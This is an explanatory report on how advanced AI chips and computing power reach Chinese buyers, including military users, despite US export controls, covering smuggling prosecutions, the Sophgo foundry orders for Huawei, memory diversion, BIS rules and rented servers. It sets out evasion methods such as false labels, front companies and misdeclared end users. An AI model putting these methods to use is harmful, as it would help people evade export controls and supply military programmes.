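Three months later, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over exports by Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that did no property business. They allegedly sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, in a scheme that ran through Malaysia and Thailand. Investigators stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise systems with H100s and one of fifty H200s. The group allegedly received almost $3.9 million from China. One defendant, an Alabama electronics dealer, is accused of supplying the GPUs.

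Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas investigation that the Justice Department made public in December 2025, led to the conviction of Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global. They pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They had falsified the shipping papers, and more than $50 million of the money came from China. Prosecutors also charged two other men, one of whom allegedly worked with buyers who told suppliers that the chips were for customers in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand. Workers at US warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", and the paperwork described the goods as generic computer parts. Customs officers who believed that description would have had no reason to ask for a licence, so it mattered more in this case than a stop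 in a third country.

On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. The indictment alleges that the company used false end-user paperwork to send servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., 2026), a paper on locating chips by radio. The servers contained A100s and H100s as well as RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards, which Chinese buyers evidently thought worth the expense of smuggling.

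A supplier that asks enough questions can also stop a scheme before any goods move. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes charges brought in March 2026 against three people who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company, to ship to China through Thailand. They are accused of trying to buy the chips, so the case is evidence of demand and method but does not show that any chips were smuggled.

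| Case | Value or quantity | Route | Charges and pleas | Military recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | Singapore, Malaysia | Two people charged, August 2025 | None named |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s; two more shipments stopped | Malaysia, Thailand | Four people charged, November 2025 | None named |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million, including attempts | From US warehouses under false labels | One man and his company pleaded guilty, October 2025; two others charged | None named |
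| Super Micro | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Taiwan, Southeast Asia | One guilty plea; one defendant awaiting trial; two fugitives | A conglomerate with military ties, unnamed |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Millions of dollars sought | Thailand | Three people charged, March 2026 | None named |
| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million | Malaysia, Singapore | Owner arrested, October 2026 | None named |

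The second fugitive in the Super Micro case is Shuwei "Sam" Shao, whom prosecutors added in December 2026 because of his alleged work for another company, Megaspeed.

### Singapore's prosecutions

Singapore police raided 22 locations in February 2025 and arrested nine people. Prosecutors charged three of them, two Singaporeans and a Chinese national, with fraud for allegedly telling suppliers that servers would stay with the declared end users. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March that the case involved servers from Dell and Super Micro worth about $390 million. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and the authorities did not yet know whether that was their final destination.

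Prosecutors charged fraud because Singapore does not treat a breach of another country's unilateral export controls as a crime in itself, but lying to a supplier to obtain goods is an offence there. For fraud, they also do not have to prove that a server reached China, only that the buyer's statement was false and that the buyer knew it.

The suppliers' check failed the same way it did in the American cases. Dell and Super Micro were selling to a company in Singapore, a normal place to buy servers, and had a written assurance about who would use them. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia then required a permit for a GPU just because it was on the US control list. Malaysia introduced a permit in July 2025 for the export, transshipment and transit of US-origin high-performance AI chips, but a smuggler can still describe the chips as something else.

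### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS, and Bloomberg and The New York Times reported that it was the largest importer in the region. A company that serves Chinese clients from Malaysia needs many GPUs, and the rules long allowed such a business, so the size of its purchases alone is not evidence of smuggling. Investigators wanted to know whether all the chips were still in the data centres.

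C4ADS found that Megaspeed had a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, its suppliers would have needed licences even for chips that never left Malaysia. C4ADS does not claim to have established where the parent had its headquarters.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. The U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice say investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

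*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report of 9 November 2026. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the agents investigating Megaspeed and wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the inquiry. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow procedure strictly, according to a Commerce official. Some officials still thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

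The two departments published their joint statement a week later, on 16 November, partly to correct what they called inaccurate information in public reporting. They did not specify which reports were wrong, or mention Teter's emails or a pause. In both accounts, the Justice Department took over in 2025. A pause at that department's request could have been meant to protect a future prosecution, so the sequence does not by itself show that Nvidia got the inquiry stopped.

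It is harder to explain why BIS waited seventeen months after the inspection to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Commerce had acted late. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Singapore's government confirmed in November that it had also investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia.

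Smugglers can get around US export restrictions by buying AI servers through companies in third countries and then sending them on to China. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about where servers would end up. The servers had been sent from Singapore to Malaysia, and Singapore's government said they might contain Nvidia chips. "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority", a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. That estimate covers China as a whole, not just its military.

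BIS announced on 23 November, hours after his return, that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. They now need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse one. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred. An Entity List decision requires much less proof than a criminal conviction.

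Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it follows all US and local laws that apply to its shipments and is conducting an internal inquiry. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in early December that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but he promised to find out what happened. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Huang also said diversion was hard to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". That explanation fits a long resale chain reasonably well but fits Megaspeed less well, since Nvidia knew the company well enough to put it on a no-sell list.

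### The first charges connected with Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment that replaces an earlier one in the Super Micro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announces charges against Shao, a Chinese businessman, alongside Liaw and Chang. It says the men diverted servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others. This appears to be the first time US law enforcement has formally connected the company with chip smuggling. Neither Megaspeed nor Alice Huang is a defendant. According to the Associated Press, the indictment refers several times to an unnamed "Owner-1" who seems to match Huang's description, but it does not allege that she did anything illegal.

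Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes the indictment in detail. The server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about late February 2025, four months before Nvidia stopped selling to it. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the manufacturer's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 Nvidia-equipped servers on Shao's behalf, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If each server held eight GPUs, as many servers in Chinese purchase records do, the order was for more than 8,000 chips.

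The manufacturer's hold stopped Megaspeed from buying in its own name, but it failed because the same buyer could return under another name, with help from a senior insider who knew who was behind the order. Liaw is also said to have encouraged Shao to place new orders after Nvidia's own ban. One message from July 2025 reads, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?"

These messages are stronger evidence than the unexplained ownership or the size of Megaspeed's imports, because a defendant allegedly identifies the hidden buyer in them. Sun's guilty plea also supports the account of the wider scheme. But no court has yet tested the evidence against Liaw, Chang or Shao, and Chang and Shao may never stand trial. Shao is believed to be in China.

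### What trade records capture

Customs data can reveal smuggling even when no one has been arrested. C4ADS searched trade records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. That is roughly the price of one server with eight H100s, so many of the shipments were probably no bigger than a typical university order.

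Customs records contain only what shippers declare, so the C4ADS sample includes only goods described accurately enough for a researcher to recognise. It misses GPUs sent in unmarked boxes or under an invented brand. The $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China in a few weeks of 2025 were worth about 38 times as much as everything C4ADS found in three years. Trade data can identify routes, including the Vietnamese and Indian ones that barely figure in the prosecutions, but it is a poor guide to volume.

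### Estimates of the total

The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It based these figures on publicly reported cases and assumptions about what share of smuggling gets reported. The range is wide because small changes in those assumptions greatly change the result.

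Rajaraman and colleagues cite a Financial Times estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia GPUs were smuggled in the three months to July 2025. The newspaper examined sales contracts and company filings and interviewed people with direct knowledge of the deals. This evidence is more direct than the evidence for the previous year's estimate, but it covers only the sellers the reporters could find. Demand for alternatives to the H20 may also have been unusually high in those months because the US government had just restricted that chip.

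The two estimates use different units, but prices in Chinese purchase records allow a rough conversion. In 2026, universities paid about $36,000 for an H100 and $62,000 for an H200. At those prices, $1 billion would buy 16,000 to 28,000 chips, or 65,000 to 111,000 if the trade continued at the same rate for a year. The annual figure is below the Center's middle estimate for 2024 and well within its range.

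The Super Micro case came to light after both estimates. By the same conversion, $2.5 billion of servers over two years would contain roughly 40,000 to 70,000 chips. If most of those servers went to China, one group of smugglers supplied a substantial part of what the Center thought the whole country had received, which would make the bottom of its range look too low. The total may also depend on a few very large operations, and any estimate based on small dealers would then be unreliable.

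For comparison, the prosecutions add up to a rough minimum of about $970 million, made up of $510 million in the Super Micro case, $160 million in Operation Gatekeeper and $300 million at Earthmade. Some of the Gatekeeper exports were only attempted, and most of the rest of the total is alleged but unproven. The total also leaves out smugglers whom investigators have not caught.

### Which cases lead to the military

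Until December 2026, US prosecutors named no military recipient in their published charges and described the buyers only as customers in China. Most of these buyers were probably commercial. A purchase of several hundred million dollars in three weeks fits the needs of a large AI company much better than those of the PLA units in the procurement records, which usually wanted one or two servers.

Jamie McDonald, the US attorney in Manhattan, said that Megaspeed's customers included "those with ties to the Chinese military", and the superseding indictment describes one of Shao's customers as a conglomerate with such ties. The Justice Department also says that Shao owns a company that develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. These statements are narrower than *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in The Korea Times, which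 describes the chips as going to the Chinese military itself. A conglomerate with military ties may also run civilian data centres, and Shao's ownership of a missile supplier does not show that the supplier received any of the servers.

An indictment can trace a server from a factory to a freight company and a city in China, where US investigators usually lose track of it, while procurement notices identify only the last seller. None of these prosecutions publicly traces an individual chip to a PLA unit. Some smuggled chips probably get there, because small mainland resellers sell the same models and military buyers use such resellers.

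### The licence requirement for five countries

BIS's November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement also covers transfers inside each country, so a Malaysian distributor needs a licence to sell the chips or servers to another Malaysian company. Some shipments already in transit had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

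The main change is that a US official now examines the buyer before the chips leave. In the Super Micro case, the Southeast Asian company had to satisfy only the manufacturer, where two of the defendants worked. Under the new rule, it would have had to apply to BIS or persuade the manufacturer to do so, and a false statement in the application would have been an offence. However, the review depends on how thoroughly buyers are checked, and BIS approved New Matrix, whose office was empty.

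The requirement has an exception for chips going to qualifying companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. The exporter must report these transactions to BIS, according to Morrison Foerster. The exception lets American cloud companies keep equipping their data centres in Malaysia without waiting for a licence each time. It could also attract smugglers, since ALX Solutions, Janford Realtor and Hao Global were all American companies. That risk will depend largely on how strictly BIS decides which companies qualify.

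Smugglers can also move to countries outside the five. BIS already required licences for a group of countries that includes Vietnam, and the new rule restores that requirement. The requirement does not cover India or Japan, although C4ADS found shipments through India and the Megaspeed order allegedly went through a Japanese company. An honest seller whose buyer in Japan seems legitimate still has no reason to apply for a licence.

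## Foundry orders placed on behalf of blacklisted firms

A blacklisted company can also get chips by having another firm order them from a foundry. These chips are Chinese designs, not US ones, but they come from the same Taiwanese and South Korean factories as Nvidia's, and US law covers both because those factories depend on American equipment. The best-known case involves Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company whose Ascend processors are China's main alternative to Nvidia's.

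### Huawei, Sophgo and TSMC

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but TSMC could keep making Huawei's chips until 2020, when a new foreign direct product rule extended the ban to chips made abroad. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei kept its design teams, but no foundry in China could match TSMC's quality or output.

Sophgo, a smaller Chinese chip designer, was not blacklisted and could still order from TSMC. TechSpot, citing Reuters and its unnamed sources, reports that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them on to TSMC. The House Select Committee on the CCP says that Sophgo ordered the dies as if they were for its own products. According to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*, Lennart Heim of the RAND research institute estimated that TSMC made nearly three million dies that matched Sophgo's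 design and probably ended up with Huawei.

Huawei's Ascend 910B has one main computing die and its successor, the 910C, has two, so the three million dies from the Sophgo orders would be enough for about 1.5 million 910Cs if none failed in packaging. US officials estimated that Huawei could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. At that rate, Huawei would need more than seven years to make 1.5 million.

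The orders came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC reported the matter to the US Commerce Department and suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied ever having a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. In November the department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced chips used for AI, and in January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List.

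The physical evidence that TSMC made the die is strong, but the evidence for how Huawei's design reached TSMC is weaker because it comes from unnamed sources and no court has examined it. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a small company to order millions of dies that match the main component of a blacklisted company's processor.

### The possible penalty

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle a US investigation. The maximum penalty is twice the value of the unlawful transactions, so a fine of that size implies sales of at least $500 million, or about $170 for each of three million dies. For comparison, Claims Journal (2025) cites the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for shipping more than $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei.

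TSMC does not appear to have settled with the US government. In April 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) noted that it was unclear how or when the matter would end. In February 2026, the US equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over shipments to SMIC, China's largest foundry. *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (Fenwick, 2026) calls this the second-highest penalty in BIS's history, so TSMC cannot have agreed to pay $1 billion before then. The House Select Committee still described TSMC's penalty as "potential" in a report from later in 2026, and neither side seems to have announced a settlement since.

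### Taiwanese and South Korean parts in the Ascend 910C

TechInsights later took apart several samples of the 910C and found TSMC dies and an older generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with components from both Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

A teardown can identify who made a part, but usually not who sold it or how long the buyer stored it. All the TSMC dies in the samples could have come from the Sophgo orders. The October 2025 findings therefore do not show that Huawei was still getting dies from TSMC after Sophgo was cut off.

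Huawei had a domestic source of chips, SMIC, as well as Taiwan. A December letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to give priority to Huawei's orders. The letter therefore goes too far when it argues that Huawei's only way to meet Chinese demand had been to obtain chips illegally from Taiwan. But SMIC makes few advanced chips and a large share of them are defective, so a stock of TSMC dies would be very valuable.

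### How high-bandwidth memory reached Chinese chipmakers

Before December 2024, South Korean companies could legally sell high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to most Chinese customers. The 2020 rule required a licence only if the seller knew that Huawei was involved in the transaction. A distributor or another chip designer could therefore buy the memory lawfully and resell it to Huawei, although the resale could break US law.

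The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its control on HBM on 2 December 2024, but sellers had until the end of the month to comply. The delay probably explains why Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that month. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so that month's shipments could supply about 875,000 of these chips. Other Chinese chip designers also use HBM, and Huawei's share of the shipments is unknown.

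Since then Chinese companies have been able to use the HBM they had stored, and they may also have found a way to import more. SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that a Taiwanese design company was having Samsung HBM packaged beside a cheap 16-nanometre processor and shipping the result to China. Export rules classify HBM by the processor it is packaged with, and this processor was too weak to need a licence. SemiAnalysis believed the solder was deliberately weak so that Chinese buyers could easily remove the memory and use it in AI chips. This is one research firm's account, and no US agency has publicly confirmed it.

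China makes very little HBM. The House Select Committee cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States and its partners made about 3,090 times as much as China in 2025. The institute expected China to make enough in 2026 for 275,000 910Cs. If the institute is right, Huawei could run short of memory before it runs short of dies, and diverted South Korean memory would matter as much as Taiwanese silicon.

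### The foundry due diligence rule

A foundry cannot easily tell what a customer's chip will do. It receives a design file, from which performance is hard to assess, and its contract may forbid it to analyse the file. Another company often packages the die, so the foundry may never see the finished product. In October 2023 BIS told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product would have more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits, and that a customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company build it into a more powerful product.

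After the Sophgo case, BIS reversed the burden of proof. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the foundry due diligence rule, required foundries and packaging companies to assume that an advanced chip was controlled unless someone trustworthy vouched for it. In its original form, the rule worked as follows:

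1. **Process.** The foundry checks how it will make the chip. The rule applies to logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with three-dimensional transistors.
2. **Presumption.** If the rule applies, the foundry presumes that the chip belongs to category 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre.
3. **Designer.** The presumption falls away if the designer is "approved" or "authorised".
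4. **Packager.** For any other designer, the presumption falls away if the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry can attest to this if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and Group D:5, which includes China. Otherwise an approved packaging company has to attest to it.
5. **Licence.** If the presumption still stands, the foundry must follow all the licensing rules for a 3A090.a chip.

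BIS based the procedure on the manufacturing process and the transistor count because companies in the supply chain can check both. They estimate the count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit per square millimetre. For packages without HBM, the rule raises the limit to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country cannot join the designer list, because BIS thinks they could face pressure to give foundries false information. The list of approved packagers had 24 companies, including TSMC and Samsung.

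An authorised designer has had less scrutiny. To qualify, a company must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a country that BIS trusts, have no location or ultimate parent in Macau or Group D:5, and give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry must also complete a questionnaire about warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much.

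This status was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, designers would have kept it only if they applied for approval, and then for at most 180 days. A week before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. For those eight extra months, a front company in Taiwan with a hidden Chinese owner still had to convince only the foundry.

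### Doubts about enforcement

The foundry rule worked together with the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. A foundry could therefore argue that a die being shipped to a packaging plant in Malaysia needed no licence even if the presumption applied. A Reuters report by Alper in August 2026 described uncertainty about whether the government was enforcing the foundry rule.

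That month John Moolenaar (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee, asked BIS for a briefing on its plans to clarify the rule and asked whether it had found any chips diverted because companies were not following the rule. His question shows that nineteen months after the rule took effect, the committee responsible for investigating the issue did not know whether such diversion had occurred, though it is not evidence that it had.

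### Whether designers can stay below the limit

The House Select Committee calls the transistor limit "a fundamental flaw". It argues that a Chinese designer can keep a chip just below 30 billion transistors and still exceed the US performance limits. It also mentions the higher limits for chips without HBM, but these do not begin until 2027.

A chip could pass the transistor test and still be controlled under 3A090.a. By a common estimate, TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit roughly 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die reaches 30 billion at about 330 square millimetres. With the same performance density as the A100, which TSMC made with this process, a die of that size would have a TPP of nearly 2,000. The A100's performance density is 6.0, and at that density 3A090.a covers any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600, so this one would be controlled. It would have about two-fifths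 of an A100's processing power, and the designer could package it with HBM.

BIS had called it "very unlikely" that a chip below the transistor limit would be an advanced AI chip. That is true of most orders, since chips below it also include processors for phones and cars, but a designer trying to evade the rule will not place a typical order. Passing the transistor test removes only the presumption, and a chip that meets the 3A090.a thresholds still needs a licence to be sent to China. The original problem would remain, however, because the foundry would have to discover for itself that the chip meets them.

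The chip industry thought the rule was too broad. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, which the association considered unlikely to be used for training AI. The same calculation gives a 7-nanometre chip of that size a TPP of about 660, far below 1,600, so the exemption would carry little risk unless someone packaged several of the dies together. The association anticipated this and offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or similar connections between dies.

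It also objected that a packaging company had to vouch for the finished chip before receiving the die. At that stage, the packaging company could describe only the planned package. This inconveniences honest companies, but it also weakens the control, because the foundry releases the die based on a plan that the customer might change.

### The November 2026 changes

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it much harder for Chinese designers to use the transistor test. Its new rule narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, as Morrison Foerster explains. South Korea's Electronic Times reported that the aim was to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries (Lee Hyung-doo, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*). The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues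 Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as a measure on rented computing power and did not mention foundries.

TSMC responded by halting affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). The affected designers can generally still use its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips do not need HBM or advanced packaging. Before the change, TSMC could decide that a Chinese design was outside the controls after checking its computing power and other features. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements. This access was not necessarily illegal, since their chips may have been below the limits.

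Samsung also told Chinese customers that it would stop some shipments until they had US licences. According to *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (Park Ji-eun, 2026), the Financial Times named ByteDance and Baidu's AI chip unit, Kunlun, as Samsung customers. Samsung did not stop all chip shipments to them, and the size of the halt is unknown. The halt also affects phone processors. An industry source expected the US government to license most of those, but thought the delays could seriously disrupt production.

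Sophgo was openly Chinese, so under the new rule a similar order would probably need a licence regardless of the transistor count. A company repeating the scheme would have to hide its Chinese ownership. TSMC now requires closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through intermediaries in Taiwan, Japan, Europe and the United States. These checks could expose a careless front company, but a nominee shareholder with no visible link to China would be much harder to detect.

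### Links to military users

The foundry order with the clearest military connection came before the Sophgo case and was not for AI chips. In 2021 The Washington Post reported that a supercomputer at a military research centre was simulating hypersonic flight using processors designed by Phytium, a Chinese company, and made by TSMC. The US government blacklisted Phytium the same week. Phytium also appears in a later criminal case over chip design software. Cadence Design Systems, a US company, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls and to pay more than $140 million over sales to the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The House Select Committee describes Phytium as one of the front entities through which the university got the software.

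The evidence about Huawei's AI chips is less direct. In a 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators argued that schemes like Huawei's threatened US security because the Chinese military had openly sought advanced chips. Their argument is evidence that the military wants such chips, but not that it received any of the dies made for Sophgo. Huawei sells Ascend processors mainly to Chinese technology and telecommunications companies, and most of the dies probably went into computers for them.

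Such chips could still plausibly reach military users. Many PLA purchase documents require domestic technology, and Reuters reported in October 2025 that more military contractors were claiming to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. A PLA unit that buys an Ascend server to meet this requirement could receive a processor with a Taiwanese die and South Korean memory. The purchase record would list it as a Chinese product, and the buyer might not know otherwise. An investigator would need to examine the processor or match its serial number to a production batch to establish where the parts came from, and nobody has publicly done either for a server in military use.

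## Rented computing power and models trained on US chips

A military user can benefit from an AI chip without owning it. The user can rent time on someone else's chip, uploading data and downloading results over a network while the hardware stays in the owner's data centre. A military unit can also use an AI model that a civilian company has trained. The chips that trained the model may have been used months earlier, in another country, by a company that never dealt with the unit.

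### Renting by military units and defence universities

In July 2024 a PLA unit published a tender for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer cluster. McFaul and Bresnick found that the supplier had to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 GPUs. A core hour is the use of one processor core for one hour, so 10 million would occupy about 18 servers with 64 cores each for a year. Core hours usually count ordinary processor cores, so the tender figure can't be used to work out how much GPU time the unit wanted.

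McFaul and Bresnick describe this as a request for controlled US hardware. The A100 is controlled, but the V100, released in 2017, falls below the 3A090 thresholds, with a TPP of about 2,000 and a performance density of about 2.5. The supplier could have met the requirement with V100s alone.

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the cybersecurity schools of two blacklisted defence universities, Northwestern Polytechnical University and Beihang University, were trying to rent H200 chips. Bloomberg could not establish whether either school had succeeded. Beihang had already issued a tender for "H200-level" computing power in late 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

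Baptista later found contract awards for Northwestern Polytechnical. In January 2026 its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, worth 441,700 and 441,000 yuan, for access to servers with eight H200s each. The school wanted them for fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model by training it on further examples, and for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The university also rented servers with eight A100s and eight A800s. In April another of its institutes paid 375,000 yuan for computing services that required at least 24 A100s, to simulate structures and fluid flow. Engineers use such simulations to design missiles and aircraft, as well as bridges and pumps.

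Renting was much cheaper than buying. If each January contract covered one server, the school paid about 7,900 yuan per chip per month. The university's management school paid about 437,000 yuan for each H200 it ordered in October, enough to cover more than four years of rent at that rate. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the saving because H200 prices in China rose sharply during the year, but a laboratory with a seven-month project still has little reason to buy.

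One rented server is enough for some military work. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told Bloomberg that eight H200s could be used to adapt a leading Chinese open model for cyber operations or for developing autonomous weapons.

The awards went to little-known Chinese suppliers, and the records contain little information about where the chips came from or where the servers were. If the H200s rented in January 2026 were in Xi'an or Beijing, they had almost certainly arrived through illegal trade. If they were in Malaysia, the owner may have imported them legally, and the Chinese supplier may only have been reselling access.

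The licensing policy that began that month addresses rental. Under its conditions, published in the Federal Register, a Chinese company that receives licensed chips must prevent remote access by prohibited users. These conditions do not apply to a dealer who rents out smuggled chips or old stock.

### Offshore data centres and their civilian tenants

The largest known rental arrangements involve civilian technology companies. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly gets computing power in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. The House Select Committee on the CCP, relying on press reports, describes about 36,000 B200s deployed there, a newer Nvidia chip too powerful to qualify under the January licensing policy. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani reportedly had before the deal. Alibaba, an online retail and cloud company, has reportedly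 trained its latest Qwen language models in Southeast Asian data centres with Nvidia chips.

These tenants are not military units or defence universities, and the reports do not describe any work for the PLA in these data centres. The companies have a commercial reason to rent abroad, because they compete with American AI developers and cannot buy the same chips for use at home. According to the committee, Chinese technology companies train their most advanced models abroad and use domestic chips largely for less demanding work, such as running finished models.

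The arrangement also depended on who owned the chips. If ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary had ordered the B200s, the seller would have needed a US licence, as BIS guidance described by Holland & Knight confirmed in 2026. Until November 2026, an independent Malaysian company could normally receive the chips without a licence and rent them to ByteDance. ByteDance could run the same programs on the same hardware in either case.

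### From a civilian model to a military system

DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. A PLA unit can therefore use a DeepSeek model on an isolated military network without renting computing power or becoming DeepSeek's customer.

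PLA tenders show that military units want to do this. McFaul and Bresnick describe several requests for systems built on DeepSeek models:

- In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber range, a network for practising attacks and defence, that could work with DeepSeek and other large models. Its required abilities included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
- In August 2025 another unit wanted a system for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and the comparison of images.
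- Other tenders sought a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles, and a DeepSeek model for use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

The PLA laboratory's May 2025 request for sixteen H100s named an Alibaba Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 70 billion. These documents are only requests, and a unit can name a popular model in a tender long before finding a good use for it.

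The evidence about which chips trained these models is strongest for DeepSeek. In its technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1, DeepSeek says that it used 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million GPU hours. The House Select Committee says that DeepSeek trained its models on restricted Nvidia chips, but the company could have bought the H800s legally before the October 2023 ban.

Less is publicly known about Qwen. The reports of training in Southeast Asia concern Alibaba's latest models at the time, which may not include the version that the PLA laboratory named. The laboratory's DeepSeek model may be the 70-billion-parameter version of R1, which DeepSeek made by retraining Llama, a model from the US company Meta, on R1's answers. If so, Meta did much of the training and had published the result for anyone to download.

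Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. McFaul and Bresnick note reports that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have also distilled US models that are not open. A military system built on DeepSeek can therefore draw on US technology through the chips that trained the model, the hardware that runs it, and the models whose answers it learned from. Chip controls directly address the chips and hardware, but not distillation.

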